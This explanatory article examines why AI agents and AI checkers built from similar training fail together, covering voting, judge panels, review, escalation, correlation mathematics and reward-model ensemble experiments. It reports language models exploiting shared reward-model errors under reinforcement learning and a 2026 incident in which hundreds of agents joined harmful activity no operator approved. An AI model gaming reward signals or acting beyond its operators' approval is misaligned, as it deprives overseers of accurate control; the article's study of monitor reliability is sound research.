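# Shared Blind Spots in AI Agents Trained the Same Way, and the Limits of Disagreement as a Signal of Uncertainty

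## How do AI agents check one another, and what does the check assume?

Cross-checking means using one artificial intelligence (AI) system's output to test another's. Several systems may answer the same question and vote, or one may grade, review or dispute what another has produced. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now routinely grade other models' test answers, filter training text for new models, and monitor models already in use. The appeal, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), is that models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators.

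An aircraft carries a second engine so that it can keep flying when one fails, but contaminated fuel stops both. AI systems with similar training can also fail together. They may have a shared blind spot, a set of inputs on which all or most of them err, so that none of them objects.

### Agents and the training behind them

An agent is a model, usually a language model, that receives a task and acts or answers, often with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Developers call the tools, and the code that connects them to the model, "scaffolding". The distinction between model and scaffolding matters when counting checkers, because a "planner", a "coder" and a "reviewer" with separate instructions may all run on the same model.

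The training pipeline is everything that produces the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual order. Developers collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. They choose an architecture (the layout of the neural network) and an objective, which for a language model is at first to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to produce a base model. Post-training refines the base model through supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The pipeline also includes the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Real pipelines often have more stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a fully open model, lists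 six. A mistake that enters at any stage can survive into the finished model.

Two copies of one model share all of this, including the seeds. Their answers to the same question can differ only because of sampling. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random. But both copies draw from the same probabilities. If a model has an 80% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, about four in five copies will give it.

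A model family is a group of models that come from one developer or are built on one base model. Its members usually share much of their data, architecture and tuning, and differ in size, seeds or later training. A family can include models from different companies. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training changes cooperation, traces the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 to Meta's Llama 3.1, and Zephyr, made by a team at Hugging Face, to a base model from Mistral. A customer who picks one model from each of two developers can therefore end up with two models from the same family.

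Even without a common ancestor, most leading models share an architecture, the transformer, and learn from overlapping parts of the internet. Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, a method called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any two commercial models share, because most developers disclose little about how they make them.

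### Five ways to check one answer

Suppose a user asks an agent what year a bridge opened. The right answer is 1932, but an old web page gives 1931, and many other pages have copied it. The agent answers 1931 in the same tone it would have used for 1932.

The simplest check is repeated sampling, in which the software asks the same model a question several times and takes the most common answer. This filters out random errors. Suppose the correct answer is 1932. If the model usually answers 1932, the vote will nearly always return that date, but if it usually answers 1931, voting makes the wrong answer more consistent.

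In a panel of judges, several other models each read the question and the proposed answer and mark the answer right or wrong, and the majority decides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces such panels to 2024 work by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Panel designers hope that models from different developers will have different quirks and that voting will cancel them out.

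In review, the second model reads the work and lists faults, and the author revises. GitHub added a feature of this kind, called Rubber Duck, to its command-line coding tool in April 2026. While a Claude model writes software, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticises its plan, its more complex code and its tests. A reviewer of the bridge answer might ask for a source or look for one. But a reviewer that reads the author's reasoning can also adopt the author's mistake. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that handing software tests to a separate agent helps only if that agent does not adopt the builder's misreading of the specification, for instance by reading the builder's code or rationale.

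In a debate, two agents may defend different answers before a judge, or several may read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. An agent that has found a newspaper report from 1932 can use it to persuade the others, but if every agent starts with the answer 1931, they have no disagreement to debate.

Finally, in escalation, the agents answer separately, the software accepts their answer if they agree, and a person decides if they do not. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) simulated this rule on patient messages with five pairs of models. Depending on the pair, 32.0% to 42.7% of the messages went to a person. Even so, agreement on the label for cases that need urgent review by a clinician was unreliable in all five pairs.

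How readily an agent should escalate depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong year for a bridge rarely matters much, but a patient whose message sits in the wrong queue may come to harm. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) treats escalation as a decision in which a model estimates its chance of being right, then compares the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from escalating. The thresholds implicit in models' behaviour varied widely, and neither architecture nor size predicted them.

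### The assumption of different failures

All five checks assume that the checker and the agent it checks fail on different inputs. If every model in the example learned the date from the copied web page, the voters return 1931, the judges approve it, the reviewer doesn't flag it, the debaters agree from the start, and the escalation rule never triggers. Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when two checkers accept the same false claim, and write that the assumption behind the checks is "almost never tested".

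Product documentation tends to overlook the difference between a partly independent check and a fully independent one. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* first says that a critic built on a different model is "less likely to share the same blind spots", then tells users that they effectively get "two independent perspectives". The first claim can be true while the second is false, and the critic's opinion is worth less the further the two models are from being independent.

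The mathematical case for asking several agents dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called the jury theorem. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability rises towards certainty as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of nine.

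If voters are more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Independence is the harder of the two conditions to judge, because it is easily confused with a lack of contact between voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems*, explain that people who never speak to each other and vote in secret can still err together through common causes, such as the same misleading witness, the same training or the same noisy room. One voter's error makes it more likely that the common cause was misleading, and therefore that the others erred too. The copied web page is a common cause of this kind. Running the agents in separate sessions keeps them from influencing one another, but the page is still in their training data.

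Applying the theorem to one question at a time restores independence, because repeated draws from a fixed model on a fixed question are independent. But the theorem also requires competence, and a model that is competent in general may be right well under half the time on a misleading question. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a tension between independence and competence. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 1932, only 20% of the time and 1931 otherwise. A majority of nine copies will be right about 2% of the time, a tenth as often as a single copy. Voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct.

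Using different models weakens the common causes of error but does not remove them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on tasks that require inferring what a teammate is thinking. Copies of one model failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Mixing models removed only part of the excess, since some cases were hard for all of them. Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) asked three models from different developers how events that people had bet on turned out. If the models' errors had been independent, combining their answers would have been about 9 percentage points more accurate than using a single model, but the actual gain was 1.01 points.

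Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, conclude that the number of agents, developers or model families in a system is a poor indicator of whether its agents will fail together. They cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents joined in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. The attack is imperfect evidence for the effect of common training, because the agents were coordinating, which could also have led them to act alike.

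### Better answers and better warnings

People use redundancy to get a better answer or to learn how far to trust the one they have. Microsoft's research agent, Researcher, has a mode for each purpose, described in the company blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Critique, one model drafts a report, another reviews and revises it, and the user receives a single, supposedly better report. In Council, a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where the two agree and diverge. Microsoft tells users they can then choose between the reports, or combine them, "with higher confidence".

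A system can do well at one of these jobs and badly at the other. Results from Kohli show how. Nine models from seven families, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli's figures give the following counts:

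| | Panel's answer right | Panel's answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 290 | 29 | 319 |
| At least one judge disagrees | 430 | 251 | 681 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

As a way to get better answers, the panel was a poor purchase. It was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. As a source of warnings it did rather better: the panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine agreed, against 63.1% of the rest. A user could learn something real from the split votes even though the vote itself added almost nothing. (Whether such signals are calibrated, so that a stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right, is a separate matter.)

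The dangerous outcome in the table is agreement on a wrong answer, because nothing prompts anyone to check it. The other three are fairly harmless. Agreement on a right answer is the goal, disagreement over a right answer wastes a reviewer's time, and disagreement over a wrong answer gives the reviewer a chance to catch it. A reviewer who checked every split vote here would have had to read 681 items, more than two thirds of the total, and would still have missed 29 errors on which the agents agreed.

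Some of those 29 are probably debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that divided the human annotators. Even so, 29 is far more than chance would produce. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would be right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on, which would leave, on average, less than one wrong answer among the 319.

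## How much does a check lose when errors are correlated?

If nine agents vote on yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 9.9% of questions. Voting then removes about two thirds of the errors a single agent would make.

Now suppose that a fifth of the questions are traps, which all nine agents get wrong, and that on the other questions each agent errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each agent is still wrong 30% of the time, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Someone who tested the agents one at a time could not tell this panel from the first. But its majority is wrong on about 20.2% of questions, which include all of the traps and a few of the others.

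### What nine correlated votes are worth

If each wrong answer is marked 1 and each right answer 0, the average of the nine marks is the share of the panel that is wrong on a question. The variance of an agent's mark, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the agent's error rate. When p is 0.3, the variance is 0.21. Averaging independent marks shrinks the variance, so the share of wrong votes stays near 30% and seldom passes one half.

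The error correlation ρ between two agents is the covariance of their marks divided by σ². It is 0 if the agents err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. The variance of a sum of n marks is the n separate variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero and only ρσ² remains. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, traces this limit to portfolio theory. Buying more stocks reduces an investor's exposure to risks specific to each company, but not to the risk that the whole market falls.

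The effective number of votes, n_eff, is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the variance above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli credits this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965). At a correlation of 0.1, nine agents are worth five independent votes. At 0.3 they are worth 2.6, and at 0.5 they are worth 1.8. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent votes, where ρ is the correlation. That limit is ten at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.5.

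In the panel with traps, two agents are both wrong on every trap and on 1.6% of the other questions, or 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125 of the total. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.3² = 0.09. The difference, 0.1225, is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance, 0.21, gives a correlation ρ of about 0.58. The nine agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes, and a thousand such agents would be equivalent to 1.7. Kohli measured a similar figure, about two, for nine real judges.

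The effective number of votes, n_eff, does not measure accuracy. Three independent agents, each with a 30% error rate, would produce a wrong majority on 21.6% of questions, slightly more than the trap panel, which has only 1.6 effective votes. Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem to correlated voters in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), and proved that a majority still beats a single voter if the average correlation is low enough.

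### Why separately made agents fail together

Some questions are harder than others, and the traps in the example are an extreme case of this. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, works out the consequences. Engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, as worn-out hardware parts roughly do.

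Their central quantity, now known as the difficulty function, is θ(x), the probability that a version drawn at random from everything the development process could produce fails on input x. For AI agents, that process is the training pipeline. A developer could estimate θ for one question by running the whole pipeline many times with different random seeds and measuring the share of the resulting agents that answer incorrectly.

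Fix a question x and draw two agents separately. Neither has any influence on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which question will come up, and the probability that both fail on a random question is the average of θ² over all of them. By the definition of variance,

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over questions. The term (E[θ])² is the answer that independence would give. Var(θ) is never negative, and it is zero only if every question is equally hard. Separately made agents therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever difficulty varies, even if their makers never exchanged a word.

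Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if the tosses were independent. Seeing one tail makes it slightly more likely that the second condition was chosen, and therefore that the other coin also landed tails. Similarly, one agent's failure is evidence that the question is hard. This evidence is strong in the trap panel, where a second agent is wrong 30% of the time overall but 0.2125/0.3 = 71% of the time when the first is wrong.

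The penalty can be much larger when errors are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which programs never fail on 99% of inputs but fail often on a few unusual ones. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times as often. Both programs in a pair still fail together about a third less often than a single program fails.

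For agents from one pipeline, the covariance between two agents' marks is Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty function. The floor ρσ² in the variance of the vote therefore equals Var(θ), which is 0.1225 in the trap panel. Collecting more votes reduces the uncertainty about how hard a question is for the pipeline but doesn't make the question easier.

By the same argument, copies of one model are usually a worse choice than separately trained models. Suppose half of the models that a pipeline could produce always fail on some question and half never do, so θ is 0.5. Two separately trained models both fail on it with probability 0.25. Two copies of one model both fail with probability 0.5, because if one fails, so does the other. In general, if average error rates are equal, copies fail together at least as often as separately trained models do.

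These are averages over all the pairs a pipeline could produce, and a particular pair can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs might fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers could rarely estimate θ for a new program, because that would take many separately written versions. Sampling many answers to one question from a finished language model takes little compute, but it only measures how difficult the question is for that model. Estimating the difficulty for the pipeline still requires repeated training.

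### What difficulty does to a majority vote

For a panel with an odd number n of agents, Eckhardt and Lee calculate the chance of a wrong majority on each question from its own θ, then average over the questions. In one of their examples, the average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of the possible programs fail. Using five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if failures were independent, the cut would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, while five would be enough with independent failures.

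As the panel grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 0 on questions with θ below one half and 1 on questions with θ above it. The error rate of a very large panel is therefore the share of questions that most agents from the pipeline get wrong, plus half the share on which θ is exactly 0.5. In the trap panel this limit is 20%. A single agent is wrong on 30% of questions, a panel of three on 23.4%, and a panel of nine on 20.2%. Going from one agent to three therefore achieves about two thirds of the error reduction possible through voting.

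Adding votes can also raise the error rate, even when every agent is accurate on average. Suppose each agent independently has a 60% chance of failing on each question in the same tenth of the questions, and never fails on the rest. A single agent is wrong on 6% of all questions, but a majority vote of nine is wrong on 7.3%, and the error rate approaches 10% as the panel grows.

In mixed cases, an intermediate panel size can be best, because extra votes help on easier questions but hurt on harder ones, and the benefit may run out before the harm does. Eckhardt and Lee construct a case in which seven versions are best. Adding more makes the system worse, although it always remains better than a single version.

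### Agents from two different pipelines

If a pipeline's hard questions are the problem, an obvious remedy is to take the second agent from a pipeline with different hard questions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model in this direction. Write θ_A and θ_B for the difficulty functions of pipelines A and B. On a fixed question, an agent from each will both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over questions gives

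P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance is now a covariance, which can be negative. If the questions that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two agents fail together less often than independent agents would.

Suppose both pipelines follow the trap pattern, with a fifth of all questions as traps and a 12.5% error rate elsewhere. How often two agents fail together depends on how many traps the pipelines share:

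| Traps in common | Both agents wrong | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 21.3% | 0.58 |
| Half of them | 13.6% | 0.22 |
| One in five, as chance would give | 9.0% | 0 |
| None | 5.9% | −0.15 |

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) shows that, other things being equal, drawing both components from one population is the worst case. Littlewood thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice, and the figures for language models so far support him. In one of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, compared with 0.36 within families.

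Even when diversity is known to help, the best way to arrange it may be unknown. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute development methods among versions for certain systems that need only one working version. For systems that take a majority vote of three versions, they found no simple rule without conditions that nobody could verify in practice.

### Two checkers and a false claim

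Consider two checkers that examine the same false claims. One accepts a share p₁ of them and the other a share p₂. Their false agreement is the share that both accept, and it follows directly from the definition of correlation:

False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap we would expect if the checkers' errors were independent, and the rest is again the covariance. The two checkers can't both accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts alone, so the rate of false agreement never exceeds min(p₁, p₂).

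Suppose the two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5%, and both review 1,000 false claims. The better checker accepts 50. If the errors are independent, the weaker checker accepts only 5 of those 50 and objects to the other 45. At a correlation of 0.26, it accepts 22 and objects to 28. In the worst case, it accepts all 50 and catches none of the better checker's mistakes. The share of false claims that both checkers accept therefore rises from 0.5% to 2.2% to 5%, even though their individual error rates stay the same.

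With these error rates, the correlation can reach only 0.69 even in the worst case, because the weaker checker makes additional mistakes of its own. A correlation of 0.26 is therefore more substantial than it may look. To account for this limit, Gorbett and colleagues also report correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the error rates allow. Here that fraction would be 0.26/0.69, or 0.38.

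The formula also shows why a more diverse checker is not always a better one. If we replace the weaker checker with one that is wrong 20% of the time but has a correlation of only 0.15 with the better checker, the two together accept about 23 false claims, one more than before. The new checker's higher error rate cancels the benefit of its lower correlation, and it will probably also raise more false alarms.

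The formula gives the chance that both agents are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this is also the chance that they agree on a wrong answer, since only one wrong answer is possible. If a question has many possible wrong answers, both agents can be wrong and still disagree, so the formula gives only the maximum chance that they agree on a wrong answer.

### The ceiling on choosing an answer

Let β, the all-wrong rate, be the share of questions that every agent in a pool gets wrong. A majority vote returns one of the agents' answers, and so does a router, a program that sends each question to the model it predicts will do best. Neither can be right when every agent is wrong, so their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. Chen credits this ceiling to the pattern-recognition researcher Ludmila Kuncheva, whose imaginary "Oracle" picks a right answer whenever any member of the pool has one.

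Any such rule can improve on the best single agent by at most the share of questions that agent gets wrong, minus β. In the trap panel this is 30% − 20%, or 10 percentage points. Majority voting already gains 9.8 points, so a better rule could add at most 0.2 more. With nine independent agents, all nine are wrong on only 0.002% of questions, so the ceiling is 99.998%. The majority is right on about 90.1%, nearly ten points lower, which leaves much more room for a better rule.

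Some of that room is usable in practice. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds where the agents' reasoning diverges and has another model compare the evidence for each branch. The system beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average across four benchmarks, partly by recovering right answers that only a minority of agents had given.

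The ceiling does not apply to a system that can write a new answer. A reviewer with access to a source might correct an error that every agent made, but would first have to doubt their unanimous answer.

Estimating β requires questions with known answers, and Chen shows how to calculate a lower bound on β from the results. Suppose a developer tests the trap panel on 200 randomly chosen questions and all nine agents miss the same 40. The developer can then be 95% confident that β is at least about 15%, so no voting or routing rule will exceed about 85% accuracy on questions of that kind. Each agent scores about 70%, so such a rule could add at most about 15 percentage points. If that gain would not justify the cost of running nine agents, the developer can decide against the rule before building anything.

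### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Researchers often summarise a pool of models by its average pairwise correlation. That number does not determine β. Consider three agents, each wrong half the time, with every pair uncorrelated, so that any two are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. At least three different pools fit this description:

| How the errors fall | β | Ceiling | Majority right |
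|---|---|---|---|
| No agent errs on a quarter of the questions; each of the three pairs errs together on another quarter | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Each agent errs independently, like a fair coin | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| All three err on a quarter of the questions; each agent errs alone on another quarter | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

In the top row, agent A errs on two quarters of the questions, one with B and the other with C. In the bottom row, A errs on one quarter alone and on another with both B and C. In both rows, A shares errors with each of the other agents on exactly one quarter of the questions. Chen uses these two pools to prove that no statistic computed from pairs can identify β. All three pools have a correlation of zero and three effective votes, yet β ranges from zero to a quarter of the questions.

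Majority voting is least accurate in the pool with the highest ceiling. When two of the three agents err together, they outvote the one that is right. When all three err together, the third error doesn't change the result, so the majority gets fewer questions wrong for the same total number of errors. A low β therefore indicates only that a right answer is somewhere in the pool.

Larger panels behave the same way. Keep nine agents with a 30% error rate and the trap panel's correlation of 0.58, but let difficulty vary smoothly, from questions that almost no agent misses to questions that almost every agent misses. (The figures below draw θ from a beta distribution with parameters 3/14 and 1/2, which reproduces the error rate and correlation exactly.)

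| Nine agents, each wrong 30% of the time | Independent | Traps | Smooth difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise correlation ρ | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Effective votes | 9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Majority wrong | 9.9% | 20.2% | 28.6% |
| All nine wrong (β) | 0.002% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| All nine agree | 4.0% | 44.1% | 54.8% |
| Wrong when all nine agree | 0.05% | 45% | 18% |
| Majority wrong when the vote is split | 10.3% | 0.4% | 41% |

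When errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 2,000 times. In the trap panel it is wrong 45% of the time, which makes it less reliable than a single agent chosen at random. When that panel splits, its answer is right 99.6% of the time, because a trap never splits the panel. A user who accepted unanimous answers and sent split votes to a person would therefore accept the errors caused by traps and have the person review answers that were almost all correct. With smooth difficulty the same policy makes sense, because split votes are wrong more than twice as often as unanimous ones. The user could not tell from ρ or n_eff which situation applied.

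Real panels need not resemble the trap panel. Kohli's nine judges were considerably more reliable when they agreed than when they split, as we would expect if difficulty varied smoothly across questions. But a few true traps could still go unnoticed among many questions of ordinary difficulty.

Such traps matter more as a pool grows. With a hundred agents, the smooth panel's all-wrong rate falls to about 3%, while the trap panel's stays at 20%. Chen proves a general version of this for the Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from pairs to larger groups. If there are some questions that every AI model gets wrong, the copula's prediction of β tends to zero as models are added, but the true β does not. On one mathematics benchmark, 67 models all failed on the same question about 2.5 times as often as the copula predicted.

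That comparison also depends on which correlation goes into the copula. The ρ used so far is the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong marks, but the copula requires the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each mark as the visible result of a hidden continuous score. For the same 67 models, the ordinary correlation averages 0.53 and the tetrachoric correlation averages 0.78. Putting the ordinary correlation into the copula makes shared failure look 32 times as common as predicted. Chen reports having made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

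## Why do agents trained the same way make the same mistakes?

The remedy for a shared blind spot depends on which stage of training introduced it. A reviewer tuned by a different company may catch an error that came from how the first company tuned its agents, but will probably repeat one that came from web pages every company collects.

### Errors and gaps in the training text

In pre-training, a language model reaches the lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 80% of the pages that date a bridge give the wrong year, 1931, the best possible predictor gives 1931 a probability of 80%. This optimum doesn't depend on the architecture or the random seed, so every model that learns the text well will tend to repeat the mistake. Popular misconceptions are errors of this kind. If instead no page gives the date, a model can only guess from related material, such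 as the dates of nearby bridges, and two models will make the same wrong guess only if they generalise in similar ways.

A direct test would be to pretrain copies of one model on different collections of text and then tune every copy identically. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, rule this out as too expensive. Image classifiers cost much less to train, and Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 of them with a ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs. For most comparisons they used only networks with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not obscure the effects of differences in training.

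Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired a ResNet-50 with other networks and, for each pair, counted the test images that exactly one of the two labelled correctly. The count was lowest when the second network was another ResNet-50 that had started from new random weights. It rose with different settings (such as the learning rate), then with a different architecture, then with a different training objective, and was highest with different training data. CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web, did better than the ResNet-50 on man-made things and worse on nature. The researchers suspect this is because the two training sets were collected independently.

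This is good evidence that networks with different training fail on different inputs, but weaker evidence that different data alone has this effect. The networks that differed most from the ResNet-50 tended to be trained with both different data and a different objective, and the result for objectives is based on only two networks. For misconceptions in language models, the case rests mainly on the argument about frequencies.

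### A common base model

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so an error in the base survives unless the tuning data correct it. Itzhak and colleagues tested how much survives using a method they call cross-tuning. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. One is the framing effect, in which a model might choose a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate".

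The models' bias scores grouped more clearly by base model than by tuning data. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. But 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same base still differed considerably. Since OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pre-training text, the experiment can't show which part of pre-training the biases came from.

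A base model also affects the reward models built on it, which developers use to tune other models. A reward model is a language model that developers fine-tune to score answers by how much human raters would like them, and its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the model built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

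When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, this gap narrowed as training went on, and it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of it. Even then, a third base, Qwen, remained apart from the other two. This is evidence that tendencies pass from a base model to the models trained from it. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake, but errors could pass the same way.

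### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

The cleanest controlled test comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common corpus. The team then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully to a user, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

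On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models performed almost identically. The largest ones agreed with human raters on 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when Eisenstein and colleagues had a language model write up to 64 summaries of a post, used one reward model to choose among them, and scored the chosen summary with the others.

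For the largest models, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick scored 2.88 on that model, 2.63 on other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 on reward models from different runs. Two reward models picked the same summary from the 64 in 43% of cases if they came from the same run, and in 26% if they came from different runs.

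A simplified model explains the inflated scores. In it, a reward model's score is q + b + e, where q is the answer's true quality, b is an error from the base model and e is an error from the fine-tuning run. Picking the highest of 64 scores favours answers with a high q, but also answers with high b and e. A second reward model built on the same base has the same b, so it overrates the chosen answer too. A reward model from a different pretraining run has its own b, which need not be high for that answer, so its score tends to be lower and more accurate.

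If this is right, averaging reward models from different pretraining runs should cancel more error than averaging models from a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues tested both kinds of ensemble with five members each. The table gives results for the largest models, as the share of prompts on which the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model:

| Reward model that picked the answer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
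|---|---|---|
| A single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five from one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five from different runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

A larger T5 model compared the answers, but it had been trained on the same human preferences as the reward models and could share their errors. The team therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs again gave better summaries than the other kind, but the two did not differ reliably on helpful replies.

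Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a reward model than picking from a list does, because it can move the language model towards answers that no rater ever saw. In this part of the experiment, all members of the ensembles turned out to have some errors in common:

- Helpful replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After training against an ensemble, the figure was roughly 50%.
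- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post doubled too.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it harder to contradict the article.

Even members from different pretraining runs scored these changes as improvements, so averaging their scores gave no protection. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had pushed the answers far from the training data, into a region where all the members extrapolated in the same wrong way. The 25 models had the same architecture, corpus and tuning data, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the shared errors. It does show that sharing a pretrained base adds to these errors, because changing only the pretraining seed removed some of them.

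### The same raters and preference data

The preference data may explain the longer summaries, since the summaries that raters preferred were slightly longer than those they rejected. Any reward model trained on such data can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and reinforcement learning then exaggerates this bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several similar biases to patterns in the training data of widely used reward models. It proposes adding pairs of answers to that data in which the one with the misleading feature is explicitly labeled as worse.

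Popular preference data can also carry the style of the models that wrote the answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular model families. According to the paper, any reward model trained on the common open datasets is likely to have the same bias, because a few families dominate those datasets. Two developers who never exchange models may therefore reward the same flaw if they use the same preference data.

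More preference data narrows the gap between reward models built on different base models. The extra data corrects errors specific to one base model, but all the reward models also pick up any flaws in the data. There is fairly direct evidence that datasets have such flaws. It is less clear how much of the error shared by finished language models comes from them, because developers of commercial models rarely disclose their tuning data.

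### Reward-model ensembles since 2023

Recent work mostly agrees that ensembles help, but that shared errors limit how much. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if reward models have no systematic bias, a language model trained on the average of n of them approaches the best achievable result, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may not meet this condition, and averaging more of them does not remove the errors they share.

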